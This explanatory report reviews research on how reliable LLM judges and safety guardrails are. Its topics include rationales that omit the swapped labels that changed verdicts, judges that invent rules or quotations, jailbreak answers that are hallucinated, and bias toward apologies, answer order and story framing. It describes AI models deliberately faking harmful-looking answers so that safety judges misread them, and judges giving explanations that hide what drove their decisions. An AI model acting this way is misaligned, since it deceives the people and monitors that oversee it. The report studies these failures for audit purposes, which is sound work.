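In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. Each judge saw two texts, picked the better one and gave a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair the researchers added invented labels, for example dating the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. Other labels gave the text's source (such as a human, an expert or an LLM)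 or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. All judges ran at temperature zero.

The study's cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. Its verdict shift rate is defined as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but the published tables contain a net figure instead. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, gives the raw numbers behind one such figure. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when its label was 2025 and in 42% when its label was 1950, a shift of 30 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

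| Judge | Labels swapped | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 / 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 / 1950 | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 / 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 / 1950 | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 / 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated / uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
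| Qwen3-235B | Black / white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The date changed the winner in at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 comparisons of factual answers, and none of its rationales mentioned it. In the earlier study, the rationales instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. An auditor could read them all without suspecting that dates affected the verdicts. The rationales should have mentioned the date even if an answer from 2025 deserves more trust than one from 1950, as it might on a scientific question.

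Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, yet its verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's. Acknowledging a cue evidently does not remove its effect, though it gives an auditor a chance to notice it. That chance mostly disappeared with the stories, where Qwen3-235B's acknowledgment rate fell to 5% and the shift barely changed. A supplier who shows that a judge's rationales acknowledge cues on one kind of text has therefore not shown that they do so on another. From factual answers to stories, the average shift across all judges and labels rose from about 18 points to 23, while the average acknowledgment rate fell from 10% to 2%.

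The last row of the table shows the opposite mismatch. Nearly half of Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping that label had almost no net effect. A rationale can mention a label to dismiss it, so a mention doesn't always mean the label influenced the decision. Still, an auditor who searched the rationales for signs of bias would have worried about ethnicity and overlooked the date in most of the judges. Gender labels had little net effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

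The acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. The 57% therefore doesn't show how often Qwen3-235B mentioned the date when the date decided the outcome. The zeros are easier to interpret, since a judge that never mentions a label also doesn't mention it when it affects the outcome.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned the same idea into a formal test and also tried a remedy. Let X be the texts that the judge compares, C the labels attached to them, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. The judge passes if, for fixed texts, two conditions hold:

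- P(r | X, C) = P(r | X). The probability of each ranking is the same whatever the labels.
- E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]. Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how strongly its wording favours one label, and E means the average. The labels must not change that average.

A judge meets the first condition but fails the second if a label changes the judge's reasons for a ranking without changing the ranking itself.

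Tapwal and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of summaries under five conditions. In the first four, the judge saw no labels (blind), labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to older software (true), those labels swapped (flipped), or official-looking badges that carried no information (placebo). In the fifth, the judge ranked the summaries with flipped labels and then saw the true ones. In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so any systematic preference had to come from the labels.

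Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, acted as judges under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. A structured version told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The remedy, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, splits the work into steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
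2. The software locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary using only the locked notes.
4. The scores determine the ranking, and the final justification must refer to the notes.

The table shows how often one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, preferred the summary labelled "LLM", or the summary in the same position when there were no such labels. Each cell covers 1,000 comparisons, with the share of ties in brackets.

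| Instructions | Blind | True labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.0% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.0% (0%) |
| Structured | 9.7% (84.0%) | 68.0% (21.5%) | 54.0% (24.0%) |
| Evidence first | 3.4% (93.7%) | 3.9% (92.5%) | 3.9% (92.8%) |

With the baseline instructions, a label turned one judge's near-even split into a unanimous vote. The other four judges started between 46% and 55% and ended between 75% and 100%. With the evidence locked first, neither true labels nor placebo badges moved any judge's figure by more than one percentage point. The fifth condition gave a similar result. When the judges learned that the labels had been wrong, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the first two sets of instructions, and 5% to 22% with locked evidence.

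The structured instructions did surprisingly badly. They produced many ties in the blind condition, but adding the labels moved Gemma's verdicts by 58 points, more than under the baseline. Judges given these instructions were also the most easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. The list of criteria, which a supplier may present as a safeguard, here gave the judge more headings under which to justify verdicts that followed the labels. The structured judge may have done badly partly because its published template puts the verdict before the explanation.

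Some models' explanations used wording that matched the label even when the verdict did not change. In those cases, the wording matched in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three models.

Much of the improvement from locking the evidence comes from the judge calling ties. A tie was mostly the right answer here, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a safety judge has to decide whether an answer breaks the policy and usually can't call a tie, so a bank should not expect verdicts on borderline advice to become as stable as these rankings. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Its main text and appendix also describe the flipped-label results differently, so the true-label and placebo results are better evidence.

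Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Tapwal and colleagues call the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a judge that always gave the same ranking and explanation would satisfy both. Locking the evidence stops the judge from rewriting its reasons to suit a score, but a label could still influence which passages it picks.

### Do safety judges do this too?

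Both studies use older or small models and test judgments of which of two texts is better, so applying the results to safety verdicts is an inference. A precise policy might leave less room for irrelevant cues, but a vague one could give the judge as much discretion as it has when judging short stories.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives more direct evidence from small guardrail models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without the reasoning on the same examples. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. With the reasoning, each verdict took roughly a hundred times as much compute but was no more accurate.

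Na then ran two tests on a guardrail of this kind. In the first, Na regenerated the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. In the second, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state detected a "harmful" verdict near the start of the reasoning with about the same confidence (0.67) as at the end. Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached.

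The 5.08% figure is weak evidence on its own, because even if the reasoning did decide the verdict, fresh reasoning about a clear case would still produce the same one. The internal readings are more persuasive, but they show only that the verdict was detectable early, not that later text could never have changed it. Na's experiments cover small models trained for this one job, so they don't show how a large general-purpose judge behaves.

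This result is less surprising given how developers train such guardrails. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that developers often give a larger model a prompt with its correct label and ask it to justify that label. The guardrail then learns from thousands of these justifications how to argue for a known answer, but nothing in them requires it to use the argument it writes to reach its own answer.

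Sometimes the rationale and the verdict don't agree. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe guardrails that call a request harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that call a request harmless and then block it. They score each record on whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. Their training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's combined score from 8.02 to 9.39 out of 10 on one group of tests, as scored by another model.

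This consistency is useful because an auditor can't use a record that contradicts itself. But the score measures how well the reasons fit the verdict, so a guardrail that decides first and then writes a fitting justification would also score highly. Wang and colleagues try to address this by training the parts of the network most involved in the rationale and in the verdict to work together. Without this training the score was 9.11, so the training accounts for a fairly small share of the gain.

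Larger judges have this problem too. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how experts and recent judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, grade students' mathematics. In two of the cases it describes, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. An auditor who read only the judge's comments would have thought the grading was sound.

A guardrail's explanation can also appear to work for reasons unrelated to its content. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that predict the consequences of an AI agent's next action and give the agent that prediction. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.46 points higher on safety and 10.49 points lower on task completion. The extra text seems to have made the agent more hesitant, regardless of its content.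 Good safety scores are therefore poor evidence that a person or model is acting on the explanations.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write long "thinking" text before the answer that users see. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by planting a hint about the answer in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in which models that followed the hint mentioned it as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

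*Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search and reports that models mentioned the hint much more often. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it 99.3% of the time in its thinking and 79.9% in its visible answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. Since both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, much of the difference from the earlier result probably comes from the hints and how mentions were counted. A keyword search also counts mentions that have nothing to do with the model's decision.

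These two models were the most consistent of those tested. Because of the gap between thinking and answer, a bank that stores only the final rationale may be throwing away the text that is more likely to mention what influenced the verdict. But the experiments used questions with hints, so the percentages don't carry over to safety verdicts.

Evidence also suggests that writing out the reasoning affects a judge's verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that normally explained themselves before giving a verdict. When told to give only the verdict, many became less consistent. On the harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed the same or improved.

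This conflicts with Na's findings less than it seems to, because Na measured the accuracy of models trained to give short safety labels, whereas this study measured how consistently general-purpose models compare answers. Written reasoning can also improve a model's answer while leaving out something that influenced it.

### What a reader can check anyway

A compliance team can use a rationale to check a verdict without knowing whether the rationale is faithful. Suppose the rationale in the bank's record quotes the policy's ban on tailored advice and the chatbot's remark that the cautious fund is the better fit for somebody seven years from retirement. The officer can confirm that both quotations are genuine and decide whether the ban covers the remark. If it does, the verdict is right, even if the judge reached it for other reasons.

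Na doubts that reasoning makes guardrails more accurate, but accepts that a readable rationale is useful for audit and suggests producing one only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guardrail that does roughly this. It reasons in internal numbers and turns them into readable text when asked. One person checked 100 of these reconstructions and found that most agreed with the guardrail's verdict and kept the meaning of the reasoning a larger model had written for the same input. But a reconstruction can meet both criteria without reporting what caused the guardrail's verdict, so a compliance file should make clear when the software wrote an explanation after the verdict.

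The quotation has to be good enough to check, and many guardrails are poor at finding the right passage. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, thinking text and final answers. The model that was best at citing evidence scored 84% to 88% (F1) on its verdicts, but only 12% to 15% on the overlap between the words it cited and the reference passages. Two careful readers might choose different passages, so some citations that didn't match the reference may still be right, but an officer can't assume the cited passage is the one that matters.

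When Wu and colleagues built their own reference data, they kept a quotation only if software found it word for word in the source, and they sent items without any such quotation to people. A bank can run the same check on every rationale it stores, which would catch invented quotations but not badly chosen ones.

Training helps a judge choose which passage to quote. Islam and colleagues trained a guardrail on prompts in which the harmful words were already marked, and it scored between 67% and 78% at finding such words in new prompts from the same collections. Short quotations also make it possible to test faithfulness directly, by removing the quoted words and checking whether the verdict changes. Islam and colleagues report that their guardrail's verdicts depended on the phrases it cited. The bank could try this test by deleting the chatbot's remark about the cautious fund and running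 the judge again. If the verdict stays positive, something other than the quoted remark is enough to trigger it.

The judge's reasons matter more when the company uses them to repair its product. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares an LLM judge with clinicians who assessed whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. When both accepted an answer, their reasons matched only about half the time, according to a model that compared the explanations. When both find an answer incomplete, they may identify different omissions, and a developer who follows the judge's explanation could add something trivial and leave the dangerous omission uncorrected. A bank has the same problem if its judge correctly flags the fund answer but gives the missing risk warning as the reason. The developers would add a warning, but the chatbot would keep recommending funds.

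Checking quotations helps much less with answers that the judge passed. The judge can support a pass by quoting ten harmless sentences and leaving out a harmful eleventh, and the officer would have to read the whole answer to notice.

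## When does a judge invent facts or accept invented ones?

A rationale can also quote a sentence that the chatbot never wrote. LLMs sometimes state false or unsupported things as fact, which is known as hallucination, and judges are LLMs too. Invented content can spoil a verdict in three ways:

- The judge invents something. It flags an answer because the bank's policy "forbids mentioning a customer's age", although the policy has no such rule, or it quotes a promise of guaranteed returns that the chatbot never made.
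- The judge doesn't notice that the chatbot invented something. The chatbot describes a savings account that the bank does not offer, and the judge passes the answer as general product information.
- The judge counts an invention as real harm. A tester asks for another customer's balance, the chatbot has no access to accounts and makes up £3,200, and the judge reports a leak of personal data.

An invented rule can lead a judge to either pass or flag an output. Passing the fictitious account is a false negative if the policy forbids misleading customers. Whether flagging the made-up balance is a false positive depends on what the bank means by a leak, and researchers disagree about cases like this.

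### Invented rules and evidence

The Cloud Security Alliance article warns that a judge may make up criteria as it goes along. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, says judges may also misdescribe the answers they assess, invent flaws or change the task. Nobody seems to have published figures in 2025 or 2026 on how often safety judges do any of this, so a supplier who says its judge rarely does should be asked for its own measurements.

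Invented rules can be hard to spot because they often sound reasonable. In a case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to check whether an AI agent wrote its user-visible text in Chinese. The text was in English, but the judge marked the requirement as met because the user had written in English. A bank's judge could similarly decide that a disclaimer makes tailored advice acceptable, which sounds like a plausible policy rule.

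The nearest figures come from other fields. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, an LLM judge flagged claims as unsupported by the source documents. The researchers checked about 25 of these claims by hand. In 38% of them, the judge had penalised harmless framing, such as a sentence restating the question. In another 4% (one claim), the step that rewrites each claim to stand alone had swapped the government for the employer, so the judge assessed a claim that was not in the answer.

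The closest evidence on invented quotations comes from a study of question answering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 LLMs to answer 222 clinical questions and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. Software looked for each quotation in the source, allowing for differences in formatting. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed. Some failures may be slight misquotations rather than inventions. A judge that must quote its evidence has to do the same copying, and companies often choose small models as judges because they are cheap.

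### Facts the judge cannot look up

In *LLM as a Judge*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, Burton, Shala and Das tested whether a judge could recognise an invented software package. They got DeepSeek-R1 to recommend installing a Python package called mlj, but the real MLJ is a machine-learning framework for another programming language, Julia. They told GPT-4 what an invented package is and asked whether the answer contained one, and GPT-4 missed it. They found several more misses with Python and Go packages. Such mistakes are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

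A company that sells a product for this problem chose these examples, and it used an old judge and gave no error rate. A newer model might well recognize MLJ. But the public package registry changes every day, and a judge has only the text in front of it and what it learned in training, so better reasoning can't establish whether a package was registered this morning. The bank's judge has the same difficulty with an interest rate that changed last week.

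Burton and colleagues had the same problem when they checked whether a target had revealed its confidential instructions. GPT-4o could not recognise the leak until they gave it the original instructions for comparison.

Even a judge with detailed criteria may overlook an invented fact if none of the criteria mention it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors, such as a wrong dose, in medical answers. For every type of error, criteria unrelated to the planted error were no better than chance at telling the original answers from the altered ones. A judge with a long checklist about tone, disclaimers and forbidden topics could therefore give the fictitious savings account a high score.

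Judges can do well at the narrower task of checking citations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an LLM judge checked legal citations, and a three-person legal team verified the citations in a sample of answers. The judge and the team agreed in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge never flagged an answer that the team had cleared, so all the disagreements were errors it missed. Most of the bad citations pointed to real laws that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% of all citations were to laws that do not exist. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well judges spot invented laws.

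When a judge doesn't know something, it can say so or guess, and a count of its correct answers won't show which it tends to do. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the remaining 40 instead of saying it doesn't know, and the second does so on 5%, the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two. A bank should therefore include some questions with no knowable answer when it tests a judge.

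### Harmful-sounding answers that would not work

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Some answers that judges count as successful jailbreaks are useless because the target model made up the content or went off topic.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem early on in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*. They tested 28 models with 16 attack methods and built a new evaluator. After a classifier flags an answer, the evaluator checks whether the text is coherent, whether any code runs, and whether factual claims match reference answers from experts. Human experts also labelled 200 answers and found 90 harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 110 answers, 40 of them wrongly, and missed 20 harmful ones. The new evaluator flagged 79, 11 of them wrongly, and missed 22. Half of the sample came from the researchers' own dataset, which they had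 designed around this problem, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, isolated the effect of tone by replacing all the real information in harmful answers with fabrications and keeping the malicious wording. Each of four models then judged 100 of these answers, using five sets of judging instructions from earlier studies. The table shows how often the models still reported a successful jailbreak.

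| Judging instructions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 95% | 83% | 92% | 65% |
| Set 2 | 91% | 45% | 94% | 47% |
| Set 3 | 90% | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Set 4 | 60% | 36% | 0% | 40% |
| Set 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Qwen2.5-32B flagged none of the fabricated answers under one set of instructions and all of them under another. Flagging none doesn't prove that it recognised the fabrications, because a judge that rarely flags anything would also score well. The judges also disagreed about answers that kept all the real information intact.

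Part of the problem is that these models lack the relevant knowledge. The same four models answered about 65% of true-or-false questions about drugs, weapons and fraud correctly, where guessing would get 50%. These models are now old, so the experiment is worth repeating with current ones.

More capable models may make the judge's task harder, because they can write convincing fakes on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told more than 80 models to respond to harmful requests with text that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed. They removed the refusals and had eight common judges score the rest from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). More capable models generally got higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes averaged 0.91, though GPT-5's averaged only 0.15. Two of the judges were designed to separate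 a model's willingness to answer from the accuracy of its answer, but they still gave Gemini's fakes 0.98 and 0.81.

A separate experiment tested whether models would choose to fake an answer, not just whether they could. Each model could refuse, comply or fake, and was given balanced arguments for each option. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on, faked 19% of its answers and complied in 1%. A judge that accepted every fake would have reported a failure rate of 20% instead of 1%. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never faked. Offering the choice so openly may have encouraged some models to fake, so these rates don't show how often they would do so in an ordinary red-team run.

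Panfilov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activations. On three open models, it flagged over 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. Customers of a hosted model can't use it because they can't see the activations. On maths problems with known answers, GPT-5 did about as well as the classifier on average by reading the target's written reasoning, though both methods failed on small models.

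Fake answers can also mislead the search for a model's weaknesses. An automated attack on a model instructed to give fake answers soon produced answers that a judge scored as harmful, but the classifier marked 96% of them as fake.

### Is a useless answer a failure?

The invented balance leaked no personal data. But the chatbot tried to answer a question it should have refused, and it might have given the real figure with access to the accounts. Researchers disagree about whether to count such an answer as a failure.

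Some researchers would not count hallucinated answers as successful jailbreaks, because they care about the harm an answer can do. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that such answers do not truly bypass a model's safety restrictions. Mei and colleagues add that counting them draws attention away from real threats.

The argument for counting it is that the safeguard failed, and the answer was harmless only because the model lacked the information. A later version may have that information, or the same model may answer correctly on another attempt. Yan and colleagues asked four models each multiple-choice question about criminal knowledge three times, with the options shuffled. The models got roughly half of the questions right all three times, but more than 80% right at least once. Some of that gap is luck, since random guessing among four options would be right at least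 once in three tries 58% of the time.

Deliberately false answers weaken the argument from willingness. A target model that invents a useless recipe to frustrate an attacker has in effect refused, although its answer reads like compliance. The judge usually can't tell from the text whether the target tried to help and failed or gave a false answer on purpose.

The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded can change the result more than a new guardrail would. In one of Mei and colleagues' tests, the same attack on the small model Vicuna-7B succeeded 78% of the time if every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 65% according to HarmBench's classifier, and 23% according to the stricter evaluator.

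*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate rules for successful attacks and refusals. An attack succeeds only if the answer contains content that meaningfully advances harm, and a refusal counts only if it is complete. An answer that promises help but provides nothing useful is neither. If a target refuses 70 of 100 requests, gives harmful answers to 10 and only promises help on the other 20, its failure rate is 10% if failures are successful attacks and 30% if they are all answers that aren't complete refusals.

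For a bank, whether the judge should count invented content as a violation depends on the policy being tested. Instructions for a crime do little damage if they don't work, so it makes sense for the judge to check whether they would. Tailored financial advice breaks the policy even if the recommended fund doesn't exist, and a customer who believes the advice may be worse off because it is false. The bank can have the judge record separately whether the chatbot refused and whether the content could cause harm.

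### Partial remedies

Written criteria for each test make the judge less likely to supply its own. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that the lack of such criteria in their evaluation systems led to misleading conclusions. People should write the criteria, or at least check them, because poorly made criteria can lower a judge's accuracy. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of judging tasks fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used criteria that a model had generated without much care.

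Looking facts up helps with names, prices and anything else that has an official list. Trend Micro's solution used an LLM to extract the package names from an answer and ordinary software to search the registries for them. A bank could check product names and interest rates against its own records in the same way. But a lookup can only confirm what the list contains, so a malicious package already registered under an invented name will pass, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge.

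Exact matching catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. In the clinical study, 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with a genuine quotation. An LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims and partially supported most of the rest. Searching the same guidelines for better quotations raised the fully supported share to 85%, so most of the claims were sound and the model had quoted too little.

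The bank can also allow the judge to answer "cannot tell". *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this in fact-checking, where judges could say that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. A panel of three models still gave a definite verdict on 6 of 35 claims with insufficient evidence and on 28 of 150 with conflicting evidence. In one of the conflicting cases, the panel's average confidence was 0.96, so a high confidence score does not rule out this error.

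Those results came from instructions that explained the "conflicting" option in detail and gave three examples of it. When Xu only listed the options, four newer judges gave definite verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. This may be because training and benchmarks often give a model no more credit for answering "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Xu takes this explanation from earlier work and did not test it. A bank that adds a "cannot tell" option should therefore explain when to use it, include cases in the calibration set where it is the correct answer, and have someone with access to the missing facts decide the cases the judge leaves open.

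## Does the judge favour certain kinds of text?

The way a chatbot phrases an answer can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge has every fact it needs. In the bank example, the chatbot recommended the cautious fund and then said that none of this was financial advice. Many acceptable answers about money end with the same disclaimer, so a judge may have learned that answers with disclaimers are usually fine. It would then be more likely to pass the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the bank's policy.

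Models pick up shortcuts like this because the shortcuts often work. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request usually apologises, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. In an invented example, people label 100 answers safe and 100 harmful, and 80 of the safe answers and 5 of the harmful ones contain an apology. A program that passes every answer with an apology and flags the rest would get 175 of the 200 right, or 87.5%, without checking for harm. If the calibration set has this pattern, we can't tell from high agreement with people whether the judge recognises harm or apologies.

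Rationales often leave out such influences, so researchers test for them much as they did with the swapped date labels. They add the feature to an answer without changing the harm in it and check whether the verdict changes.

### Five changes that leave the harm in place

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families this way. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about child sexual abuse, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The judge had to say which answer in a pair was safer, or call a tie. The researchers tried five changes:

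- an apology in front of an answer that then continues as before
- an invented reference to an authoritative source
- a closing offer to help with something else
- a longer wording with the same meaning
- a swap in the order of the two answers

In the first test, the judge compared an answer with a near-identical copy, such as one with an added apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage the original won. A fair judge scores 0, and a judge that always prefers the altered copy scores 100.

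The second test was closer to real use. The judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the feature to all the answers from one of them. The score is the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points. The table shows the two features with the largest effects, for seven of the judges. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured the first answer, and a negative number means it favoured the second.

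| Judge | Apology: near-identical pairs | Apology: two models compared | Position: near-identical pairs | Position: two models compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 62% |
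| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always called an answer safer when an apology was added to the start of otherwise identical text. The effect shrank to 15 points when the judge compared answers from two different models, presumably because those answers differed in ways that mattered more. The order of the answers had a larger effect when they really differed, moving win rates by up to 29 points, whereas most judges recognised near-identical answers in either order.

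The more relevant test depends on what the company compares. A bank that checks this month's chatbot against last month's may have many pairs of nearly identical answers, and a new version that only apologises more could look safer. Comparing two products from different suppliers is more like the second test. Neither test covers a judge that reads one answer and returns a verdict, which is the usual arrangement in red-teaming. An apology might still affect that judge, although position can't because there is only one answer.

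The other three features mattered less. Longer wording changed win rates by at most about two points, and in the near-identical pairs several judges preferred the shorter text. Earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in those studies could have contained more information. Invented sources either had little effect or counted against an answer, by up to eight points in the comparison of two models. The offer of further help made almost no difference in that comparison.

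None of this is random variation. Some judges changed up to 5.7% of their choices when the researchers repeated an identical run, but those changes mostly cancelled out and moved win rates by less than one point.

A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much these features affected its verdicts. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, but apologies hardly changed its verdicts. Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 71%, and preferred the apologetic copy by 66 points. In most families, the larger models agreed with people more often but were not consistently less affected. A supplier who reports only a judge's agreement with human reviewers has therefore not shown whether the judge favours certain kinds of text.

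All 11 judges date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the apology test on current judges. The RAND toolkit provides a partial update, showing that layout changes could still disrupt newer judges' scores.

Position effects also appear outside safety. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked four open models, also from 2024, to choose between two answers to ordinary questions, then reversed the order. The judges contradicted themselves in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would produce about 50%, so the higher figure means the judges were partly following position. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this preference, but every contradicted pair becomes a tie, and any real difference between the answers is lost.

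### The same harm told as a story

Eiras and colleagues tested judges that read one answer at a time. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and instructed another model to rewrite each one as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report, and as a story, while keeping the meaning and information the same. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news versions.

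The judges were four open models built for safety work. The table shows their mistakes on the original answers and on the stories.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 50): original → story | Harmless answers flagged (of 50): original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

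The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 when the harmful content was written as a story. Three of the four judges became more lenient towards stories, while Llama Guard became slightly stricter. Bulleted lists made every judge marginally more accurate.

WildGuard's overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, because it raised fewer false alarms while missing more harm.

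This kind of error can distort a red-team report. Suppose that asking for a story and asking directly each produce 100 harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier would flag about 88 of the direct answers and 64 of the stories. Storytelling would then look like the weaker attack, and an adaptive search would run fewer tests of it.

WildGuard's increase amounts to only five of the 50 harmful answers, and all four judges date from 2024. Eiras and colleagues also found that adding text meant to deceive a judge could make one of the four classify every harmful answer as safe.

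### Whose definition of harm does the judge apply?

A company normally gives the judge its policy and assumes the judge applies it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, using 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specifically for safety checks. The judges mostly classified users' requests as safe or unsafe, and the results were similar when they classified chatbots' answers.

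In the first test, removing the policy from the judges' instructions changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The judges had evidently learned a definition of harm in training that was close to the policy's, so including the policy added almost nothing to their accuracy.

They then changed the policy in two ways. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information on the listed subjects was unsafe, so a question about where to find help with self-harm would break the rules. In a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

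The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with their training. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most correctly classified over 95% of a set of texts about sport and other subjects. Some did worse when the rule conflicted with what they had learned. In a second test, the judges applied the same rule to ordinary requests, all of which counted as safe under it even though some were truly harmful. Several judges, including both Claude models, got more than 15% wrong.

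When the researchers removed the word "safety" from the task and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions as before, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to a new policy. The changes didn't always improve accuracy. Under the first altered policy, accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, when the judges also assessed the chatbots' answers, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. These figures give equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, so guessing would score about 50%. A bank that tries neutral labels should check the results against its calibration set.

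#### Stricter is easier than different

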